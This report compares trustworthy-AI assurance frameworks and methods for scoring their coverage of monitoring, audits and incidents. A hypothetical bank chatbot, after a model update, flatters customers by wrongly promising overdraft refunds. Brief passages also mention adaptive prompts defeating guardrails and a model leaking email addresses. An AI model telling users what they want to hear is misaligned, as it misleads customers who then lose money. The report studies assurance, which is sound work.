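# Comparing trustworthy-AI assurance frameworks and their coverage of large-scale AI systems

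## What assurance frameworks are and what large-scale systems demand of them

Trustworthy AI is AI that meets stated requirements, such as safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability. Assurance means gathering and judging evidence so that other people can rely on a claim about an AI system or its developer. An assurance framework is a published document that sets out principles, steps, controls or tests for this work. Governments, standards bodies, academics and AI companies have written them. Some are lists of questions for a project team, and others are standards that an outside body can certify against.

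Frameworks largely agree on what makes an AI system trustworthy. The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), a body of independent experts that the European Commission set up in 2018, names seven requirements: human control, safety and technical robustness, privacy and careful data handling, transparency, fairness, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found that the high-level governance frameworks they outlined either drew on these seven or overlapped heavily with them. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a trustworthy system works reliably and safely, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy and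 keeps harmful bias in check. People can also understand its output, find out how it was built and hold someone accountable for it. The two lists cover much the same ground, except that only the European one includes the well-being of society and the environment. However, two frameworks can both list fairness and still call for quite different evidence of it.

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. In its *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) divides assurance into measuring (collecting data on how a system performs), evaluating (judging its risks and effects, for instance against a benchmark in a standard) and communicating the result to those who need it. The goal is what DSIT calls justified trust, meaning trust that rests on reliable evidence, because people can trust a bad system or refuse to use a good one.

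*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance more strictly, as the grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. The system must be operating within its defined scope, and the confidence must hold throughout its lifecycle. An assurance claim states what people need to be confident of, and an assurance case is the structured argument, with evidence, that the claim is true. Both conditions are harder to meet for large-scale AI systems than for a targeting aid or a medical scanner, because the scope of large-scale systems is hard to define and they keep changing.

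### Assurance, testing and legal compliance

Assurance requires more than testing. Someone must also decide whether a test result supports the claim, whether the test conditions resembled real use, and who should be told. Kapusta and colleagues give an example of how good tests can still provide poor assurance. A security team probes a robot's software for the usual weaknesses and finds none, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Both checks are sound within their limits, but neither group tests whether a doctored image held up to the robot's camera could make it move dangerously.

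Standards also matter, because they let an outsider judge what a result is worth. DSIT writes that "without standards we have advice, not assurance."

Legal compliance is separate from assurance. Regulators and courts decide whether an organisation has met its legal duties, and assurance can supply evidence for that decision. A company that completes a voluntary framework in good faith can still break the law, and its product can fail users even if it is lawful. DSIT lists the compliance audit, a review of whether an organisation follows its own policies and the applicable rules, as one assurance technique alongside risk assessment, bias audit and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system satisfies a specification). Assurance and compliance overlap most where a law requires assurance work. For example, the EU's AI Act obliges developers of high-risk systems to document the systems'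 accuracy, robustness and foreseeable risks.

### The main types of framework

AI HLEG turned its seven requirements into a checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), after a pilot that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. Teams building or buying a system assess themselves by answering questions such as whether it has a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. They may skip questions that do not fit, and AI HLEG states that it does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

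NIST's framework is the best-known example of voluntary risk management. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) found it among the most cited in nine earlier reviews. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the work into four functions: govern (set policies, roles and a culture of attention to risk), map (establish what the system is for, who is involved and what could go wrong), measure (test and track those risks) and manage (decide what to do about them and act). Organisations may choose among the categories and take most of them in any order. NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

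ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. According to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the standard's requirements include an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, a risk assessment process and a process for assessing effects on individuals and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. An outside body can audit the organisation and certify it. Since July 2025, certifying bodies have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which IEC (2025) describes as a set of requirements supporting their competence, consistency and reliability.

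An **audit procedure** tells an auditor what to do and in what order. SMACTR, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020, guides a company's internal auditors through scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering documents and records that the development team produces), testing and reflection before a product's release. Researchers at Oxford and Bologna developed capAI in 2022 in response to the conformity assessments in the then draft EU AI Act. It covers a system from design to retirement.

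A **technical scheme for recording evidence** specifies what developers write down and in what form, so that a later examiner can trace a result to a particular dataset, model version or test. NIST's draft templates for public documentation of AI are close to this type. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST intends to pass the finished draft to a standards body. Auditors can do little without good records, though records alone do not prove that a system is safe.

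A **frontier safety framework** is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The company typically names the levels of capability that would worry it, says how it will test for them, and commits to safeguards for any model that reaches one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is an example. The company writes the policy, applies it and can amend it.

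These frameworks cover different things. A team completes ALTAI for one system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certified company can still release a poor model. A frontier safety framework covers a developer's models and a short list of extreme dangers. A supplier may therefore follow two of these frameworks without establishing whether the chatbot it sells to a bank treats customers fairly.

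### Three senses of "large-scale"

The simplest assessment examines one system with one purpose, once, before release. Many assurance techniques still have roughly this form. For example, DSIT defines conformity assessment as taking place before a product reaches the market. This form suits a tool that sorts X-rays in a hospital, as long as the hospital keeps the same scanner. People call AI systems "large-scale" for several reasons, and each makes a different part of this form unsuitable.

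#### A general-purpose model with many uses

A general-purpose model has no single purpose. It can draft contracts, tutor children and write software, and its developer will never have a full list of what customers do with it. AI HLEG asks teams to define risks and risk levels for each specific use case, which is sensible advice that a model developer cannot fully follow. The developer can test the model's capabilities, but whether it is good enough for mortgage advice in Portuguese depends on facts that only the organisation offering that advice has.

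Some claims about a model hold across its uses. If a model reliably refuses to help with nerve agents, one good evaluation by the developer serves every customer, and each bank need not repeat it. Even for these claims, a single evaluation has limits. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails on an AI system is robust against every adaptive adversarial prompt, where attackers adjust their wording in response to the system's replies. The result concerns determined attackers and does not estimate how often an ordinary user would get past the guardrails. But it does mean that testing a fixed set of defences once, at release, is not enough.

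*Mind the Gap*, an undated paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, similarly states that some assurance mechanisms already work for narrow applications, while those for systems built on large language models "remain in their infancy."

#### Very wide deployment through a chain of suppliers

A system can also be large because many people use it, which makes rare failures a regular occurrence. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations. A pre-release test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching a case, but at ten million conversations a day, about a hundred people a day would receive such advice. A bigger test would help, but the failures also depend on what users type, and no test set covers all of that.

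Widely deployed AI systems usually involve several companies. One trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a third offers the product to its customers. NIST observes that those in charge of one part of this process often cannot fully see or control the others, so a later decision can undo careful work at an earlier stage. An assessment by any one company therefore covers only its own part. Because many products use the same model, one fault can appear in hundreds of organisations in the same week, and each may mistake it for a local problem.

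#### Many fast-changing agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. An organisation may run dozens or thousands of agents that pass work to one another. Assurance then has to cover the behaviour of the group rather than a single system. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2), not counting longer chains, and replacing the model behind one agent changes 49 of those pairs. NIST names interaction with other AI systems as a source of risk. AI HLEG wants systems to behave reliably even when other agents, human or artificial, act against them, though stating that aim is easier than deciding which pairs to test.

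Kapusta and colleagues point out that a system can drift away from the behaviour that testers approved if it learns in use or its surroundings change. They ask for continuing monitoring, periodic re-testing and strict control over which version of each component is running. In their framework, a declaration of assurance lapses if the activities that maintain it stop.

Human supervision is only a partial solution. AI HLEG acknowledges that letting a person intervene in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, and says that systems with less oversight need more extensive testing and stricter governance. This advice is hard to follow for large groups of agents, because the settings people can supervise least are also the hardest for testers to reproduce before release.

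### When the model changes after approval

A hypothetical but ordinary case combines these difficulties. A bank buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions about accounts and fees. The supplier built it on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. In March, bank staff test the chatbot with 500 questions, check the answers against the bank's terms, and approve it. In May, the developer updates the model. The new version is better at most tasks but slightly more likely to tell users what they want to hear, and it sometimes tells customers that the bank will refund an overdraft charge when the terms rule that out.

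| Party | What it has after the update | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model itself, both versions, the record of what changed | The bank's terms, and so any way to tell that an answer about refunds is wrong |
| Software supplier | The chatbot's instructions and settings, perhaps advance notice of the update | The model's inner workings and the bank's complaints file |
| Bank | Conversation logs (if the contract grants them), complaints, the tests from March | The old version for comparison, and possibly any knowledge that an update took place |
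| Customer | One wrong answer | Any reason to think it part of a pattern |

The bank would probably be the one to notice the change, and only if it were monitoring the chatbot. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system and its effects after it has gone into use. Repeating the March test would be a weak start. Suppose the chatbot used to give a wrong answer about refunds once in every 1,000 questions on fees and now does so three times. A fresh set of 500 such questions would still produce no errors about 22% of the time, so the bank could conclude very little from a clean result. If staff instead check 10,000 real conversations about fees, they should expect around 30 errors, up from ten, which is hard to miss. This check requires a baseline from before the update, people who know the terms well enough to mark the answers, and an agreed number of errors at which someone acts. Complaints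 also help, but customers who are wrongly promised a refund have no reason to complain until it fails to arrive.

An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria. Sources differ on who may carry one out. AI HLEG defines an audit as an independent examination that gives third-party assurance, while SMACTR is a procedure for a company's own staff. This report uses the term for both internal and third-party audits. The bank's internal auditors can inspect the approval file, the logs and the contract, and they can test the chatbot by asking it questions. But they cannot inspect the model's internals, and if the developer has withdrawn the old version, they cannot run the old and new versions side by side.

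Hiring an outside firm does not by itself solve this, because the bank cannot grant access it does not have. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists training data, models, and information about a system's management and governance as things an assurance provider may need, and reports providers' complaints that they often fail to get them. Companies withhold them to protect commercial confidentiality, because they put delivery first, or because they do not realise what risks their systems pose, and some fear that sharing too much would weaken their security. The developer might instead offer the bank an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which would be evidence that the developer has a system for managing its AI work but would not help the bank find out why the chatbot began promising refunds in May.

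**Who must be told if harm follows?** Some customers spend money they expected to get back, and a few miss a rent payment. Incident handling covers detecting, containing, investigating, reporting and learning from such events, as well as near misses. The bank can easily contain this incident by blocking answers about refunds and sending those questions to its staff. Affected customers need to know because they have lost money, and the supplier and the developer need to know because only they can correct the product or the model. Whether the bank must also inform a regulator, and how quickly, depends on the country, the sector, the severity of the harm and the contracts along the supply chain.

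If the update caused the fault, every other firm whose chatbot runs on the same model may have it too. The first bank does not know who those firms are, and the developer may know only the suppliers it sells to. A warning would have to go up the supply chain from the bank to the developer, then back down through each supplier. That will happen only if every company along the way has a channel for receiving such reports and a reason to pass them on.

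## How frameworks are compared on common criteria

To find out which framework could have helped the bank notice sooner that its chatbot was promising refunds, someone has to ask the same questions about several frameworks and record the answers so that other people can check them. Each question is a criterion. "Does the framework require the organisation to monitor a system after release?" is a usable criterion, but "Is the framework strong on monitoring?" is too vague because two readers could interpret it differently.

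### From documents to scores

Comparisons differ in how they choose frameworks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) started with documents its researchers knew, followed up the references, and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations, ending with 13 widely discussed frameworks. A set this small can be read closely, but this way of searching favours documents that are already well known. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) instead included every document in an archive that met fixed conditions, which gave 684 US federal documents on AI. The archive mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, so healthcare and finance can look lightly regulated when the relevant duties are in medical or banking law.

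The comparison also depends on which versions of the documents are scored. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, tell evaluators to list every document with its date and legal status, and to freeze the list before scoring. Otherwise, an evaluator who dislikes a result could look for another document that improves it.

Next, the researchers decide where their criteria come from. Each source draws attention to some things and away from others.

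| Source of criteria | Typical question | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Does the framework address fairness? | Monitoring and incidents, which few lists of principles name |
| Lifecycle stages | What must happen after deployment? | Which harms people should look for |
| Risk lists | Does the framework address leaks of personal data? | Who must act, and when |
| Law | Does the framework help a company meet its duty to report incidents? | Good practice that no law demands |
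| Practice in other industries | Does the framework ask for a safety argument like a carmaker's? | Problems peculiar to AI |

McCormack and Bendechache sorted 63 publications under the seven European principles, after a search that first returned 971 papers. Incident handling is not one of the seven, so a reader has to look for it under robustness or accountability. Hung and colleagues used a list of 24 risks, which shows whether a document discusses a risk such as fraud, but not whether it requires anyone to monitor for it after release.

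The researchers then break each document into passages that they can judge one at a time. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, did this for ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework, focusing on AI in road transport. They wrote each obligation as a single sentence, with its clause number and the minimum evidence needed to show compliance, which gave 154 obligations. They dropped eight of about 45 obligations in the AI Act because they fall on outside bodies such as market surveillance authorities, and ten of NIST's 72 subcategories because they deal with groundwork rather than controls. They report the duties of outside bodies separately, as gaps, which keeps those duties from being lost in the comparison.

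Coding means labeling passages, for example as "monitoring" or "incident control". A keyword search can find candidates, but as Prabhakar and colleagues note, only the surrounding text shows whether a provision applies and whom it binds. Language models now do much of the coding. Hung and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify their documents, after a trial that compared several models with expert reviewers on six documents. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, human authors compared the passages a model extracted with those they had extracted themselves, and reviewed every label the model proposed.

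Hung and colleagues scored a document 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it gave measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. A document that describes how an agency governs AI scores 1 under "governance failure" unless it also explains how those arrangements might fail. They report breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk, separately from depth, the share of those documents that score 3. Depth was below half for nearly every risk, so counting mentions alone would have made the documents look far more thorough than they are.

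#### Agreement between coders

If only one person codes the passages, nobody can tell how much of the result depends on that person. Researchers therefore have at least two people code the same passages independently and measure how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them. Suppose two coders each find incident handling in 10 of 100 passages, and they give the same answer on 90 of the 100. Coders who labelled at random at those rates would still agree on about 82, since most passages are a "no" for both. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

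κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

One person's grade for how well a framework handles incidents deserves caution, because people can disagree even about whether a text acknowledges a risk. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, people judged whether passages acknowledged any AI risk at all. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa between a language model and a person ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, a good result for the model, although a model and a person can agree on a mistake.

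Prabhakar and colleagues recommend a weighted kappa for graded scores, which treats scores of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. They want evaluators to calculate it before discussing their differences and to keep the original scores, since the scores agreed after discussion don't show how often the evaluators disagreed.

### Coverage matrices and the completeness check

The simplest way to present the results is a coverage matrix, with topics down the side, frameworks across the top and a mark in each cell. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, list 70 risks in ten categories. Their matrix compares eight of these categories with 18 outside frameworks. Bias, privacy and security each have close matches in ten or more of the frameworks.

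A cell in a matrix can overstate what a document covers. In this matrix, a category earns the top mark if a single risk within it has a close match. ISO/IEC 42001 gets the top mark for bias and fairness. The authors set out only one fairness risk in full, and it shows how such a match can arise. They link it to a control that requires an impact assessment, but acknowledge that the standard does not list which risks the assessment should consider. A company could meet the control without measuring whether its system treats women and men alike.

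A matrix also shows coverage only of the topics its author chose as rows, so even careful marking can't reveal gaps in other topics. For example, a matrix with rows for privacy, bias and security could have every cell ticked even if none of the frameworks addressed incident handling.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison in reverse, checking whether their own taxonomy covered each item on an outside list. They used NIST AI 600-1, a 2024 companion to NIST's risk management framework that names twelve risk areas for generative AI. They chose it because it is short and self-contained, and because it sorts risks by what can go wrong, as theirs does. The taxonomy covered seven areas directly and four partly. It lacked the twelfth, intellectual property, which they reported as a gap rather than claim a weak match. They argue that an existing entry covers leaks of confidential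 material, but that an audit of a system cannot measure copyright and patent questions.

This is a fair test, and more than most framework developers attempt, but the result depends on how coverage is counted. The taxonomy covers 58% of the areas directly and 92% if partial coverage is included, and its own developers judged which areas were partially covered. The test can also only find gaps in areas that NIST lists. None of NIST's twelve areas is about AI agents, so a taxonomy that omitted agents could still have scored 100%.

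Another way to look for missing categories is to label risks without a preset list. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which tracks AI risks in companies' annual reports, normally sorts them into ten fixed categories. As a check, its researchers had a model generate its own labels for 100 mentions of risk. The model produced 107 labels for 96 of the mentions, and the researchers merged these labels, many of them near-duplicates, into eight themes. Six themes matched existing categories, and the other two were close to one. The check found no major omission, but four of the ten categories never came up in the sample, so it could not show whether those four were sound.

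### Crosswalks and ontologies

A crosswalk matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. It helps an organisation that must satisfy several frameworks and would rather not write three versions of the same risk register. Butt and colleagues explain in unusual detail how they decided that two provisions match. They put three questions to each pair:

- **Intent:** do both provisions require the same action on the same thing? If not, the authors never merge them, however similar the wording.
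- **Evidence:** would one document satisfy an assessor checking either provision? If not, the merged control needs two documents.
- **Strictness:** does meeting one provision always mean meeting the other? If this holds in one direction only, the stricter provision sets the standard.

Sometimes neither provision is stricter. The AI Act describes in detail how a person must be able to intervene in a high-risk system, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires human oversight as a documented part of how the organisation manages AI. Meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other, so the merged control includes both requirements. Applying these rules reduced 154 obligations to 12 controls and the supporting documents from 37 to 20. The researchers then ran the finished set of controls through their own software on four deployment scenarios, but no practitioner has yet tested whether an auditor would accept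 it.

Matching controls can also hide differences between the frameworks as wholes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the same three frameworks and finds that they differ in legal force, in what they govern and in how they understand risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not satisfy an article of the AI Act, even if a table pairs that article with an ISO clause, because the certificate covers the organisation and the article binds the provider of a particular system. Matches are also rarely one to one, since a single article may correspond to parts of several clauses.

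Dhiman's point about risk matters most when risk is scored. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk regardless of how a particular system performs. A bank that follows NIST's framework might find few errors and little bias in its own credit-scoring system and conclude that the remaining risk is modest. Both conclusions can be correct, because the Act classifies a type of use while the bank assesses one system. Dhiman argues that the bank should record both rather than average them into "medium".

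An **ontology** goes further than a crosswalk because it maps concepts and the links between them formally, so that software can search it. Butt and colleagues describe one that links the AI Act's risk requirements to ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. The ontology's developers tested it with queries to a public repository of AI incidents. The Eticas taxonomy works partly in this way. It separates a risk (worse outcomes for a protected group) from the mechanisms through which it appears (barriers for disabled users, poorer service for some groups), and grades each link to another framework as exact, close, broader, narrower or merely related. Of the ten links for that risk, nine are close and one is broader.

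This precision prevents some common confusions, such as a table that lists "biased data", "discrimination" and "lack of team diversity" as if they were the same kind of thing. But people still decide which concepts to link and how closely, and formal notation can make a debatable link look settled. A link also doesn't show whether a provision is any good. For example, an ontology could correctly link "incident" to "reporting duty" in a framework that sets no reporting deadline and names no recipient.

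### Scored rubrics

A scored rubric tries to capture quality. It is a set of criteria with written rules for awarding each score. Prabhakar and colleagues wrote one for national AI policy, with 25 criteria that they divide into narrower indicators scored from 1 to 5. Two of the indicators concern subjects that matter after release:

| Score | Deployment and monitoring of AI systems | Independent audits |
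|---|---|---|
| 1 | No consideration | No mention |
| 2 | A mention without detail | Encouragement, but no duty |
| 3 | Some guidelines | A duty for some high-risk uses |
| 4 | Clear requirements, including performance tracking and risk assessment | A duty for most high-risk uses |
| 5 | A comprehensive framework, including continuous evaluation and adaptation | A duty for all high-risk uses and strong encouragement for others |

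Another indicator covers compliance monitoring, meaning whether the authorities check that companies obey the rules. A country could score well on it without requiring anyone to measure how deployed systems perform.

The levels for audits are easier to apply than those for monitoring. Two evaluators can usually agree on whether a law requires audits for some high-risk uses or for all of them, but they may well disagree about when "some guidelines" for monitoring become "clear" ones.

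The rubric also usefully scores legal force separately from detail, so Singapore's voluntary but thorough guidance gets 2 out of 5 for force without losing marks for clarity. It helpfully distinguishes provisions that a proper search did not find, which score 1, from those the evaluator could not check, for example because no reliable translation exists. The evaluator marks these unchecked provisions "not scorable" and leaves them out of the average. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet applied the full rubric to the eight jurisdictions they discuss. They note that other researchers have graded companies' frontier safety frameworks in a similar way, on 65 criteria.

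In a long rubric, the overall score can hide a large change in a single item. Under the default weights, deployment and monitoring makes up one-fifth of a criterion, which makes up one-fifth of a category, which makes up one-fifth of the overall score, so it counts for 0.8% of the total. A country that dropped from 5 to 1 on this item would lose only about 0.03 points overall. The authors acknowledge this problem and tell readers to begin with the category results.

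### How the scoring rule decides the winner

Even with only three criteria, the ranking rule can determine which framework comes first. This example uses three invented frameworks, scored from 0 (nothing) to 4 (a full procedure that a team could use).

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Auditing | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Incidents | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain average | 2.00 | **2.67** | 2.33 |
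| Lowest score | **2** | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average (incidents 0.6, others 0.2 each) | 2.0 | 1.6 | **2.2** |

Y has the highest unweighted average, X has the highest minimum score, and Z ranks first when incidents carry most of the weight. These differences come from how the scores are combined, not from changed scores or misread documents.

A plain average is a compensatory score, because strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. For example, Y's excellent monitoring and auditing make up for its lack of anything on incidents. That may be acceptable to a company that already has a good incident team. A company without one would be better served by the lowest score, which is non-compensatory, because detecting a fault achieves little if nobody knows what to do next.

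A weighted average is still compensatory, but the weights change how much each strength can offset. With monitoring and auditing weighted equally, Y leads until incidents carry about 43% of the weight, after which Z leads, so the ranking depends on weights that someone has to choose. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, criticise earlier security assessments for relying on weights set by expert judgement, which another organisation may not reproduce. Prabhakar and colleagues accept that weights involve judgement, but ask evaluators to declare any special weights before scoring and to report the result under equal weights as well.

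Hung and colleagues use something in between, the geometric mean, to combine how often documents address a risk in a given sector with how thoroughly they do so. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so a very low value for either sharply lowers the result. For each of the three invented frameworks, the equivalent is the cube root of the product of its three scores. X and Z then tie at 2 and Y falls to 0. Because a single zero makes the whole result zero, Hung and colleagues add a small minimum value for thoroughness.

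The Eticas auditors prefer to grade a system by its worst result, because an attacker can choose which method to use. In their worked example, GPT-4-0314 revealed a person's email address in 0% of trials after seeing no examples of doing so, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The average is 45%, but they base the grade on the 84%.

#### Why averaging levels is doubtful

A more basic problem with averaging is that the levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. A 2 is better than a 1, but nothing shows that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. If 1 stands for a mention and 2 for a requirement, many people would say that the step between them matters more than any other. If that step counts for four points and every other step for one, the levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7. The levels keep their order, but the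 averages become 5.0 for X, 4.7 for Y and 4.3 for Z, which moves X ahead of Y.

This change does not affect the lowest-score rule, which depends only on the order of the levels. The rule does assume that a 2 for monitoring is comparable with a 2 for incidents, which is also a judgement. Prabhakar and colleagues say that their five levels are not equal steps, but average them anyway to provide a summary. Averaging is defensible if readers treat small differences as meaningless. The safest course is to publish the separate scores and check whether the ranking holds under more than one reasonable rule, because a ranking that changes with the rule does not establish which framework is best.

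### Threats to validity

The most common mistake is probably counting a mention as a requirement. A yes-or-no matrix gives the same tick to a framework that suggests "considering" monitoring and one that obliges staff to check 500 conversations a month. Hung and colleagues guard against this by requiring a paragraph or so, but that can reward length, even though a one-sentence duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours may be worth more than a page of advice.

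People who propose a new framework often draw up the table that compares it with older ones. Huang and colleagues compare their security assessment method with eight others on eight dimensions they chose, and theirs is the only one with a "yes" in every yes-or-no column. This can happen without dishonesty, because people build a framework to supply what they think others lack and then use those same features as criteria. Butt and colleagues, whose framework also comes out best in their table, include a column on whether each framework deals with the separate tiers of a transport system, such as vehicle, roadside and cloud. A general framework had no reason to cover these tiers. They acknowledge that they selected the other frameworks through a targeted review rather than a systematic one.

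Huang and colleagues also mark down one framework for not doing something it was not meant to do. Their table gives MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, a "no" for tying its inputs to engineering evidence, although they say that ATLAS is not an assessment method. A fairer table would record each framework's purpose and allow "not applicable" as an answer.

Reliance on one coder is hard to spot because the finished table looks the same as one coded by several people. Dhiman worked alone and says the combined taxonomy still needs field testing. Readers can at least check a few rows against the original documents, starting with any that would change a decision.

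Comparisons also go out of date. Butt and colleagues say the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply in August 2026, and mention a proposed delay in a footnote. Dhiman reports that in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move the date to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Plans based on the earlier date would be at least sixteen months early, though the duties themselves had changed little.

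### The case for comparing anyway

Without a comparison, a buyer has to rely on a framework's reputation or its own documentation. If a comparison table cites the passage behind each score, readers can at least challenge the scores. For example, a reader who thinks framework Y deserves a 1 for incidents can look up the passage, change the score and see whether the ranking changes.

Findings also become more credible when comparisons with different methods agree. Hung and colleagues found that US federal documents rarely discuss the risks of several AI agents interacting, and seldom in detail. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, working with different documents and a different list of risks, found close matches for agent risks mainly in frameworks written for agents. The AI Act and NIST's main framework had only weak matches, and ISO/IEC 42001 had none. One author's choice of criteria is unlikely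 to explain both results. They do not prove that agents fall outside the rules, since, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, a general duty can cover agents without using the word. But a company that runs many agents would have good reason to check whether its chosen framework gives usable guidance on them.

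## Reviews that map what frameworks contain

A company looking for guidance on monitoring, auditing or incidents can start with reviews that cover dozens of frameworks. It still needs to check whether a review counted every mention of a topic or only usable procedures.

### How far through the lifecycle frameworks reach

The earliest of these reviews are now mainly of historical interest. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, searched in November 2022 for methods of assessing AI risk and kept 16 that were fairly concrete. They left out academic proposals because they wanted frameworks that organisations were already using. Nine came from governments and only one, Microsoft's impact assessment template, from a company.

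Seven of the 16 frameworks named no lifecycle stages, and six covered every stage from planning to monitoring. The other three covered some stages, but only one, a health-care assessment from the Ada Lovelace Institute, included monitoring. In total, seven frameworks explicitly covered the period after release. Xia and colleagues conclude that the frameworks generally consider the whole lifecycle, which somewhat overstates their own results.

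They also looked at what a team should do once it has found a risk. Five frameworks set out specific mitigations, seven mentioned mitigation without specifics, and four left it out. Only two considered the risks that remain after a fix or that the fix itself creates, each in a single question. For example, a fix can create a new risk if the bank whose chatbot promised refunds blocks the topic and sends customers to its staff, because those customers may wait days for an answer. None of the frameworks set out what resources each step needs.

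Two researchers extracted the data independently and settled their differences by discussion, but deciding which frameworks were "concrete" enough to include was partly subjective. The review is also dated because it covers an August 2022 draft of NIST's framework, which has since been finalized.

Narayanan and Schoeberl (2023), in *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*, wanted to help organisations choose. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, they sorted more than 40 "process frameworks", meaning qualitative guidance that sets out tasks to carry out. They asked whether each suited a development team (engineers, data scientists, product managers) or a governance team (executives and others who oversee the work). They also recorded whether it focused on a system's components, such as data and models, on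 its lifecycle, or on characteristics such as fairness. Counting the entries in their matrix gives this distribution:

| Focus | Development team | Governance team |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics only | 5 | 9 |
| Components only | 4 | 0 |
| Lifecycle only | 0 | 7 |
| Components and lifecycle | 3 | 5 |
| Components and characteristics | 2 | 4 |
| Lifecycle and characteristics | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 4 |

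Of the 21 frameworks with a lifecycle focus, only three are for developers. Two of these concern datasets and the third concerns testing multi-agent systems, so an engineer would find little help in them with the whole lifecycle of a chatbot.

The gap comes partly from how Narayanan and Schoeberl sorted the frameworks. The development column holds only frameworks made up entirely of tasks for developers, but most frameworks in the governance column include such tasks too. A framework that covers a system from planning to retirement will almost always include some management decisions, such as approving a release, so it tends to be placed in the governance column even if engineers would find it useful.

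Their search method also shaped the matrix. They began with three well-known templates for documenting data and models, followed the citations in both directions, and added frameworks from AI newsletters and colleagues' suggestions. They excluded regulation, standards from bodies such as ISO, and the guidance on buying AI that the bank would have needed. The matrix does not score monitoring or incident handling, and a framework with a lifecycle focus may offer little on either. Only one title in the matrix, *What to Do When AI Fails*, is explicitly about incidents.

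### Who has tools for the later stages

A framework may call for monitoring without explaining how to do it. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, therefore reviewed tools, meaning practical aids such as checklists, templates and software. The distinction between tools and frameworks is loose, and their review counts ALTAI as a tool. Their searches returned 1,313 papers, from which they selected 226 tools with a clear user or lifecycle stage and a usable method. They placed each tool in a grid of six groups of people and nine lifecycle stages.

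Only 82 of the 226 tools (36%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether the tools were usable or effective, and even an invented case study counted as evidence. The review relied on each tool's own documentation, so it may have missed later tests of the other 144 by other researchers, though a busy company is unlikely to look for those tests.

The 82 validated tools are unevenly spread over the lifecycle. Many cover several stages, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

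| Stage | Share of the 82 validated tools |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI is worth using | 17% |
| Formulating the problem | 33% |
| Collecting data | 50% |
| Processing data | 54% |
| Building the model | 60% |
| Testing that it works | 48% |
| Validating it against set criteria | 51% |
| Deployment | 23% |
| Monitoring | 27% |

Most of the validated tools address the work of developers (78%) or designers (54%). Far fewer address organisations' leaders (18%), end users (11%) or affected communities (10%).

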